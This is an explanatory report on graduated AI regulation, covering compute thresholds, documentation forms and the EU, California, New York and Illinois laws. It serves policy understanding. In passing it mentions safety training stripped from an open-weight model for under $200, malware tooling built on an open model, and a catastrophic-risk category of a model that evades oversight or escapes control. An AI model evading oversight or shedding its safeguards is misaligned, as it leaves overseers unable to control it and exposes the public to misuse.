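# Graduated AI regulation: documentation, testing and controlled access to training data

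## What lies between open and closed AI, and between a ban and no rules

Graduated AI regulation places duties on the people who build AI systems and makes those duties heavier as the systems grow more capable, without banning the systems. Its main tools are mandatory documentation, required testing, and controlled access to training data. People tend to overlook these tools in public debate. They ask whether powerful AI should be open, so that anyone can download it, or closed, so that it stays on its maker's servers, and whether governments should ban dangerous AI or leave the industry alone. Most of what a government can do lies between those options, and understanding it requires knowing what an AI model consists of.

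### The parts of a model

A developer is the company or group that trains a model and makes it available; EU law calls it the provider. It starts with a mathematical structure full of random numbers and a very large collection of text, images or computer code, called the training data. It then runs training code on specialised chips. For a language model, the code feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of words, the numbers have become useful. They are called the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. Regulators use it as a rough indicator of how capable a model will be.

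When someone types a question, a different program, the inference code, loads the weights and computes an answer. The developer usually puts a system prompt before the question. This is a set of written instructions, normally hidden from the user, that sets the model's tone and lists what it should refuse. Filters may screen inputs and outputs. The running system also produces operating records such as usage logs, audit trails and performance figures. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) lists eight components in all, adding the hardware, the applications that people see, and the human labour.

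Developers can open or close each part of a model separately, and they do. Nobel and colleagues rated well-known models part by part, and four of their ratings show how much the mix of open and closed parts varies.

| Model | Training data | Training code | Weights | Usage logs and performance records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Private | Private | Private | Private |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Private | Private | Public, restricted licence | Private |
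| DeepSeek R1 | Private | Private | Public, permissive licence | Private |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | Partly open | Public, permissive licence | Public, permissive licence | Private |

Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is more open than any of these. Ai2 (2025) released the weights and the full 5.9-trillion-token dataset used to train them (a token is a word or part of a word). Developers can also publish their training records, as Meta did in 2022 when it released OPT with a logbook of its training run.

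A closed model can have a partly public system prompt. Claude's weights are private, but Anthropic publishes the core prompt of its consumer apps, including old versions. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations and got back detailed rules that are not in the published text. According to the model's reply, further blocks of instructions follow the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. Anthropic's *System prompts* page states that the published version applies to some chats with web search turned off.

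The word "open" can obscure differences in access. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, uses "open weights" for models whose weights anyone can download and "open source" for those that also come with their data and code. By that standard, most of the well-known open models are only open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Licences can also restrict how open models are used. Lambert notes that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to it once they pass a $20 million threshold.

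### Why "open or closed" is the wrong question

The habit of asking whether AI is open or closed comes from open source software, according to Nobel and colleagues. Publishing a program's source code under a suitable licence lets other people inspect, repair and reuse nearly everything of value in it. No single component of an AI system does the same. People can learn little about how a model behaves from its code alone, and the weights determine its behaviour but don't show what went into the model. Nobel and colleagues want policymakers to ask what is open, how open it is, and for what purpose.

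The risks and benefits of openness depend on which part of an AI system is published. Published weights let a hospital run a model on its own machines without sending patient records anywhere, but they also let criminals build WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails, on top of the open model GPT-J. Publishing training data exposes a developer to copyright suits, but it also allowed an investigator to discover thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used training set. No outsider could have checked a private training set this way.

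If openness is all or nothing, the obvious response for a worried government is to ban it. Nobel and colleagues argue that this makes prohibition a realistic option, which it never was for open source software. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required safety certifications for the most powerful models and placed continuing duties on their developers. A developer that has published its weights cannot patch or recall the copies, so it could not have met those duties. In practice, the bill would have prevented the open release of these models without explicitly banning it.

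The argument is persuasive for data, code, prompts and records, where a rule can require a little more or a little less. It is weaker for model weights because, as Nobel and colleagues acknowledge, a developer can attach conditions to a download but cannot take it back. The decision to release weights therefore remains close to a yes-or-no choice.

Others had attacked the binary before. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access:

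- fully closed, like DeepMind's language model Gopher, which nobody outside the company could use;
- staged release, like OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out in four sizes over nine months in 2019;
- hosted access through a simple interface, like the image generator Midjourney;
- access through an API, a channel by which other companies' software can send requests to the model, like the original GPT-3;
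- downloadable, with some components held back;
- fully open, like BLOOM, which more than a thousand researchers built in public.

Each step down the list makes outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control, while each step up concentrates power in a few rich companies. A model also may not stay at the level its developer chose. Stability AI planned to release its image model Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted version appeared.

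Seger and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), likewise called open versus closed a "false dichotomy". *Beyond Release* (2025) added that availability is only part of access. A model that few people can afford to run is less accessible than its licence suggests. An easy-to-use chat window, meanwhile, can let a wrongdoer with few computer skills use a closed model. Basdevant, François and colleagues, in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), separated the model from the system around it, arguing that safety depends heavily on where and how people use a model.

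### Three tools applied to one release

The gradient describes what a developer chooses to release, which is separate from what a government can require of the developer. A closed company can face heavy requirements while an open one faces almost none.

Suppose Larkmoor, an invented developer, has just finished a general-purpose AI model, the EU AI Act's term for a model that can do many tasks and that others can build into many products. Larkmoor trained it on a crawl of the public web, a licensed archive of medical journals, and two years of its customers' chats. It plans to sell access next week and publish the weights a month later. With no rules, it could do both without disclosing anything.

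Documentation rules would require Larkmoor to write two documents. The first, for regulators and companies that build on the model, would record how Larkmoor built and tested the model. The second, a public summary, would describe the web crawl, the journals and the chats in broad terms. A customer might learn from it for the first time that its conversations went into the training data. Nobody would have to approve either document, and readers would have to trust Larkmoor that both are accurate.

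Required testing would subject Larkmoor's model to a capability evaluation, a test of what it can do and especially of whether it can do something dangerous. Testers might give the model a simulated company network and see whether it can break in. The result depends on elicitation, the effort they put into bringing out the model's full ability with better prompts, added tools or further training. Almost any model looks harmless if testers make little effort. A rule may let Larkmoor test its own model or require an outside evaluator. Larkmoor also plans to publish the weights, and other people will then alter the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for under $200 of computing. Testing Larkmoor's model with its safeguards in place would therefore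 reveal little about copies without them.

Controlled access would let approved people inspect the training data for a stated purpose and under set conditions, without the developer publishing it. A researcher vetted by a public body might search the chats for patients' names on a secured machine and take away only the findings. A regulator could use the same access to check whether the public summary is true. Ai2 argues that researchers cannot judge claims about safety and reliability from a model's outputs alone, and need the data, code and evaluations behind it. Controlled access would give them some of this material for models whose developers will never publish it.

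The tools also make each other more useful. Inspectors can use documentation to decide where to look. A good score on a medical safety test, for example, means much less if the training data included the test questions, and someone needs access to the data to check.

### From no duty to prohibition

These tools fill the middle of a longer scale. What changes from step to step is who decides whether Larkmoor's model comes out.

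| Step | What Larkmoor must do | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Nothing | Larkmoor |
| Disclosure | Write the documentation, publish the summary | Larkmoor |
| Testing | Run capability evaluations and report them | Larkmoor, unless the law ties a consequence to a result |
| Inspection | Open its data or model to approved outsiders | Larkmoor, though outsiders can now contradict it |
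| Licensing | Get permission first | The regulator |
| Prohibition | Not build it, or not release it | The legislature, in advance |

The biggest change comes at licensing, because the regulator can then stop Larkmoor by doing nothing, whereas on the lower steps it has to find a reason and act on it. The steps are not ranked by cost, and a month of serious outside testing could easily cost a small developer more than a licence application. The boundaries between steps are also blurred, since a testing rule with a pass mark is already close to a licence.

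California's AB 2013 is a disclosure law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The state's SB 53 is also mostly a disclosure law, requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their most advanced models. The EU AI Act covers several steps. It generally requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data, and it places stricter duties on providers of systemic-risk models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this second group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises both groups.

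People who want to stay low on the scale have different motives. Lambert, who builds open models, lists investors protecting their portfolios; large companies that gain when models become cheap; scientists who need models they can examine in detail; people who don't trust any single group to control such a powerful technology; and people in the tradition of the free software movement, who object to control itself. Some would accept a good deal of disclosure, which directly helps the scientists, but most resist the upper end of the scale. American policy has so far tended to favor their position. The federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026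 and decided against it.

Toh and Jain argue for tighter restrictions. A developer that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, cut off abusers, fix faults or withdraw the model entirely, but it can do none of this to copies made from published weights. They would therefore sort AI systems into three tiers: bounded models for learning, open to anyone; stronger models for research and business, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises; and frontier systems, which only vetted organisations could use and whose weights nobody could download. They also want a ceiling above the top tier, past which no one should build or deploy a system. An independent body would define the tiers by capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record, and a system would be placed in the highest tier that any one of these indicates. This last rule is severe, since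 even a modest model offered for trading on financial markets would fall into the top tier because of its field, and its weights would have to stay private.

How fast open models catch up matters to both camps. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. Mozilla, using a different measure, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months. For those who want stricter rules, this means that a dangerous ability in a closed model will appear in a freely downloadable one within three months or so unless something prevents it. Their opponents can answer that a restriction in one country would delay this very little, because many of the leading open models come from another.

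### The "regulated source" proposal

A proposal called "regulated source" offers a more radical alternative to open and closed AI than any of the three tools. A publicly accountable body would set standards for organisations that want to develop or use powerful AI. Those that met the standards would have to share code and know-how with one another, and nobody else would get it. This is meant to prevent both a catastrophe after open release gives careless people dangerous abilities and domination by the few companies or governments that keep such abilities to themselves. Compulsory sharing should also ease the race between developers, since a firm gains less from being first if it must share what it finds. The nearest existing model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully, although it cannot make private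 companies share their technology.

Critics object that regulated source would centralise control more than closed development does. Today anyone may write an AI system and decide who gets to use it. Under regulated source they would need the body's permission, and unless it is clear who governs that body, the scheme starts to look like nationalisation. Defenders reply that every organisation that qualifies would receive the shared code, so more organisations would have the technology than when each firm keeps its code private. They add that governments, academics and civil society groups could run the body jointly.

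Defenders of regulated source focus on how many organisations would hold the technology, while critics focus on who would choose them. The critics are right that one body would have that power, whoever sits on it. The number of holders depends on the standards for qualifying, and either strict or loose standards would undermine the proposal. Only a few large companies would meet strict standards, while loose ones would let many organisations hold the code, and one leak, such as the one that spread Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, would turn regulated source into open source. Documentation, testing and controlled access are less demanding, because none of them makes Larkmoor hand its code to a competitor or seek permission to train.

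## Deciding which developers are covered and how duties rise

Whether Larkmoor has to document its models, test them or give access to its training data depends on the law's trigger, the fact that brings a duty into force. Legislatures and their critics mainly discuss five triggers: how much computing went into training, what a model can do in tests, how many people use it, how much its developer earns, and whether a regulator has named it. Most laws combine triggers, using one to decide which developers are covered and another to decide how much they must do.

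California's SB 53, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can easily determine, before training or release, that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are sensible, but a trigger for coverage could meet all of them and still have little to do with danger.

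### Calculating training compute

Training compute became the standard trigger partly because a developer can estimate it on the back of an envelope:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training compute is approximately 6 × the number of parameters (the model's weights) × the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight per token, with two used to make the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the total is about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

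The lowest relevant threshold is 10^23 operations of training compute, which the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use as a sign that a model generating text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. The EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois start at 10^26.

| Line | 70 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters | Size that reaches the line on 15 trillion tokens |
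|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (EU, general-purpose) | 63 times the line | 360 times the line | 1.1 billion |
| 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) | 63% of the line | 3.6 times the line | 111 billion |
| 10^26 (three US states) | 6% of the line | 36% of the line | 1.1 trillion |

Estimates for real models are close to these figures. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models, estimates 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and lists Llama 3 70B among models just under 10^25. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the formula should count only the weights used. If the 400-billion model used 40 billion at a time, its total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, well below the EU's upper threshold, even though it still had 400 billion weights.

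Developers know early how much computing power a training run will use, because training on this scale requires reserving it in advance. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 floating-point operations in training, or of learning that they will.

Outsiders know much less about a model's training compute than its developer does. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold of 10^25, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Its list from mid-2025 has 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that it believed were below it but could not rule out.

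### What a compute line misses

Developers can most easily stay under the threshold by starting from an existing model. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and giving a model unusually large amounts of computing when it answers. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

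Developers can also get around a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. The New York State Senate's original text of the RAISE Act set the line at 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, and it also covered any model distilled from one above that line. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both the distillation clause and the cost floor with California's wording. The amendments reopened the distillation loophole for the sake of a common rule with California.

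Reasoning models opened a wider gap in thresholds based on training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, which performs better when it uses more computing to answer a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. A law that counts only training operations treats a model the same whether it works on a problem for two seconds or two hours. None of the threshold regimes compared in *Beyond Training* attaches any duty to computing at run time.

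Which computing counts toward the threshold is also open to argument. It's unclear whether a developer must include the computing that generated its synthetic training data, a run that failed and restarted, or an experimental technique that added nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but they worry that each state could answer them differently and that a company near the threshold will choose whichever answer keeps it below.

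The same threshold covers more models every year. When the Biden administration first used the 10^26 threshold, in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado names Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first to do so, and cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. For the EU's lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

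These complaints call for opposite changes to the compute threshold. To cover only a handful of leading models, a legislature has to raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper. But to cover every model with a given dangerous skill, it has to lower the threshold, since better methods produce the same skill with fewer operations. A single threshold can't do both, so the legislature must choose between these aims. The EU Act is closer to the first. It defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that it is inferior to them. The Commission can also change the threshold, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature.

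Defenders of compute as a measure reply that it only has to be good enough to decide which developers to examine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so few companies have to comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts compute as one measure but recommends against using it alone.

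A regulator can use compute to identify large projects in advance, and no other trigger seems to make this as easy. But compute is a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

### Capability, users, revenue and designation

A trigger based on tested capability would cover a small distilled model that can break into computer networks, but not a huge one that can't. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 uses this kind of trigger. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), officials maintain a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the process to operate as a classified intelligence function, without public rulemaking, so a developer may never see the threshold.

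The order's system is voluntary, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause that disclaims any mandatory licensing. But the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. If so, American developers need something close to a licence to release their models, and the government hasn't published the conditions for getting one.

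Capability triggers miss any dangerous ability that testers fail to find. They also take effect late, since nobody can test a model before it exists, and some risks arise during training. If discovering a dangerous ability brings regulation, a developer can avoid regulation by not looking for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive perverse, because the public currently relies on developers to look.

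Counting users catches models that matter because many people and companies depend on them. A flaw in a system with hundreds of millions of users can do great damage even if the model has no extraordinary ability. The EU Act makes user numbers one ground for placing a model in the systemic-risk group, and its Annex XIII presumes a high market impact at 10,000 registered business users in the Union. But a model has no outside users before release, when testing is most useful, and never gains any if its developer uses it only internally. Downloaded copies are hard to count, and a developer could keep its official numbers down by selling through resellers or not asking people to register.

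Revenue is the easiest trigger to check, because companies already keep audited accounts. It identifies firms that can afford compliance staff but misses a laboratory that relies on investors' money, however powerful its models. It also takes effect late, because SB 53's upper tier depends on revenue in the preceding calendar year. A company whose sales pass $500 million in March stays in the lower tier until January. A company couldn't avoid the upper tier by moving its model into a small subsidiary, because the law adds up the revenue of all companies under common control, but it might by staying formally independent of a rich backer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that a company-size threshold may also cover large firms from other industries that are only exploring AI. The state laws avoid this by requiring that a developer also meet the compute threshold.

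Designation lets a regulator cover a model that falls below every fixed threshold. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations because of its tested capabilities, its number of users, how easily it scales or the tools it can operate. This closes many loopholes, but only for models that the regulator has heard of and has the staff to assess, so a developer can escape notice by disclosing little. Designation also makes it harder for honest developers to predict whether they will be covered. Larkmoor, with its 70-billion-parameter model, could confirm in an afternoon that the compute presumption did not apply, but it could still be designated.

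### Who the four laws cover

The EU Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. The three state laws share a narrower definition, covering a "frontier developer" that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (in practice, a general-purpose one) with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

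| Law | Who comes in | Who has heavier duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models (indicative line 10^23) | Providers of systemic-risk models: presumed above 10^25, or designated | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 | Those with revenue above $500 million | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California, with research exemptions | Same as California | Signed and amended; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
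| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and the Empire AI research consortium. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which in practice excludes almost no major developer.

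The lower tier carries few duties in all three states. A frontier developer with modest revenue publishes a short report of basic facts about each new model, reports serious safety incidents, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. A developer with revenue above $500 million must also write and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, and report regularly on the risks of using its models internally. Of the three states, only Illinois also requires an annual outside audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

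Suppose Larkmoor earns $40 million a year and its model has 400 billion parameters. The model falls in the EU's top tier, but none of the three US state laws would treat it as a frontier model, whatever its developer's revenue. To come under those laws, Larkmoor would have to train a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters on the same data. It would then stay in the lower tier until its revenue had grown more than twelvefold.

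The US rules could change quickly. A bipartisan House discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, uses the same 10^26 threshold but would override state laws on AI model development for three years, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, is also challenging AB 2013 in court on free speech grounds. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling in the company's favour could put the disclosure rules in all three states in doubt, though opponents of the suit quoted there think this is unlikely.

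### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base coverage on the company than on the model. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to banking, where supervisors watch the institution because its products change constantly. Company budgets change more slowly than training methods, and legislators without technical training can understand them.

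A company-wide duty also covers risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might let a rival state steal an important algorithm, or hire a saboteur. It might also combine a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker model that has it.

But spending, like compute, is an input. A small team that distils a dangerous model for a few million dollars would escape a $1 billion threshold. The clause would also cause disputes about which research counts and what a company really plans to spend. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for other kinds of rules and discuss mixtures, such as a model-based trigger for duties that cover the whole company. The state laws already come close to that. A company is covered once it trains one model with more than 10^26 operations, and if it is large, its framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and its own staff's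 use of its models.

### What compliance costs and whom it favours

Critics argue that such duties entrench the largest firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over much more revenue. Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax," and Crowell & Moring describes the annual audit as the most demanding part of the Illinois law, but neither estimates the cost. If compliance cost a hypothetical $2 million a year regardless of a company's size, it would take 0.4% of revenue at a company on the $500 million line and 5% at Larkmoor, and a start-up with sales of $1 million could not pay it.

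The burden of documentation also depends on the model's training cost. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimates that training with 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, while the Commission estimates that 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. Documentation costing $200,000 could therefore rival the cost of training a model near the EU's lowest threshold, but would add only about 1% to the cost of training one at the systemic-risk threshold.

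The argument that regulation entrenches incumbents looks weak for the state laws, which if anything put incumbents at a slight disadvantage. The laws impose no duties on developers below 10^26 training operations, and few on those above that threshold with revenue under $500 million. New York will fund its new office by charging only large developers, each a proportionate share of the cost. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same arrangement.

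This criticism is stronger in the EU, where the systemic-risk tier has no revenue condition. Larkmoor, with its $40 million, would have to do the same kinds of model evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity work as Google. The Act does call for simpler ways for small firms to meet the basic duties, and for reporting commitments in the upper tier to reflect a provider's size. These provisions reduce the paperwork more than the testing, which is likely to be the expensive part.

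OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the state's House passed it, published a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws. The heavy duties begin only at $500 million in revenue, so they would stop very few of OpenAI's rivals, although critics can read its support as a market leader welcoming a barrier to competition. It is more likely that a company already doing much of this work prefers one standard to several.

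Exempting small developers sacrifices some safety. According to SB 53's findings, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and California may then need additional legislation.

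## Requiring technical documentation

Once a law covers Larkmoor, someone has to decide what it must document. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, would start by asking who will read the information and what they will decide with it. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope advises it. They give the example of Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Reports, which describe misuse of the company's models so that governments, security teams and other developers can spot similar threats.

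Technical documentation has three main groups of readers. Regulators need figures they can check. A hospital that builds a triage tool on Larkmoor's model needs to know what the model does badly and how long a patient record it can process. Members of the public may want to know whether their own writing or conversations were used to train the model.

One document rarely suits all three, because developers will tell an official in confidence things they would not publish. Google, for example, declined to disclose its training compute to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It argued that exact figures, combined with the number of parameters, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach".

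### What the EU requires, and who gets it

The EU AI Act requires two documents. *Annex XI* sets out the contents of the first, which officials can request. This document describes the model's purpose, architecture, size and licence, and how the provider built it, including the design choices, training data, computing and energy. Providers of systemic-risk models add their evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and how the parts of the system fit together. The second document goes to companies that build on the model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists its contents, which leave out computing and energy but add practical matters such as software versions.

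The annexes list topics without specifying how much to write about each, but the Model Documentation Form does. The form is part of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) combines the contents of Annex XII and the general part of Annex XI in the form and marks which readers get each field.

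| Fields | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, model name, release dates, earlier models it derives from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Use policy, intended uses, suitable products | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integration instructions, required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
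| Training steps and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data: type, broad origin, cleaning methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data: how obtained, scope, checks for illegal content and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data: amount | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training time | Days | Range | No |
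| Energy used in training, computing used for a sample task | Yes | Yes | No |

For Larkmoor's 70-billion-parameter model, the AI Office could learn that training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A national authority would see only the order of magnitude, 10^24, which doesn't show how close the model came to the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. The hospital would learn that the model has between 50 and 100 billion parameters, but nothing about compute. This largely answers Google's objection, since only the AI Office sees the exact figures and it must by law keep them confidential. However, giving the hospital only a range relies on a generous reading of Annex XII, which lists the "number of parameters" among the information the hospital should receive.

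The Form recommends a length for most written answers, from 20 words on the architecture to 400 on the training process. The recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words, and the hospital would get about 1,100 of them. That is enough to outline how Larkmoor built its model, but far too little for anyone to rebuild it.

The Form's one serious gap is that it has no field for test results. Article 53 of the Act, in the text reproduced by Better Regulation, requires all technical documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation, although Annex XI lists them only for systemic-risk models. Larkmoor could complete every field without giving the AI Office any test scores. A drafter who borrows the Form should add a field for them.

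The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the full Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta is not listed, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still meet the Act's documentation duties, but they have to demonstrate compliance in another way.

### What California requires

SB 53 requires documents for the public, and they cover different matters. In AGORA's copy of the law, a large frontier developer's safety framework must describe its approach to ten topics:

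- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- applying safeguards when a model may cross a threshold;
- reviewing risks and safeguards before release or extensive internal use;
- using outside assessors;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering;
- responding to safety incidents;
- making sure that staff follow the framework;
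- managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that evades oversight.

All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

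The law lets developers set their own thresholds but requires them to follow the frameworks they publish. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is hard to break. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

Developers must also publish a report with each new model. Smaller frontier developers must give a website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, most of which would already be on a product page. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken under the framework. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

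Neither document has to cover training data, computing or energy. The public in California therefore learns something about how a large developer judges danger but little about what went into the model, which EU officials can learn a good deal about. A law meant to provide both kinds of information needs to require a confidential file of exact figures and a public account of the risk decisions.

### Deadlines, updates and storage

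Providers must have the EU documentation ready when they place a model on the market, and developers must publish SB 53's report by the time they release the model. They should start documenting well before then, because within a year the engineer who chose the data filters may have left. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) found that data documentation was often an afterthought, and advised teams to assemble it as they collect and process the data.

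Deciding what should force an update is harder. The Code requires one for "relevant changes", including new versions of the model, but doesn't define the term. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer decides what is substantial and explains how in its own framework. A drafter could instead list events that require an update, such as further training, a new type of input, the removal of a safeguard, or a test result above a set threshold. Larkmoor would then have much less room to argue that its June release was only a minor revision.

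Large developers in California must review their frameworks every year. They must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so a company can loosen a safeguard a few weeks before it explains why.

Signatories of the Code keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's market release. SB 53 requires developers to keep redacted material for five years. If the hospital's tool fails in 2031, investigators will need the documentation the hospital relied on in 2026. The Code also requires signatories to supply necessary extra information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, because the hospital can't wait months while it is building the tool.

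### From model cards to the Transparency Index

These forms grew out of two voluntary proposals from 2018. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components, to record each dataset's purpose, contents and method of collection. The EU Form's questions about intended uses resemble model cards, and its questions about data resemble datasheets.

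Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that only 44.2% of models had a model card. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites this result and adds that the cards' contents often departed from established guidelines. The percentage gives a student's abandoned experiment the same weight as a model with millions of users.

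Leading companies were also becoming more secretive. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) pointed out that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data. The Index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in the latest edition (2025).

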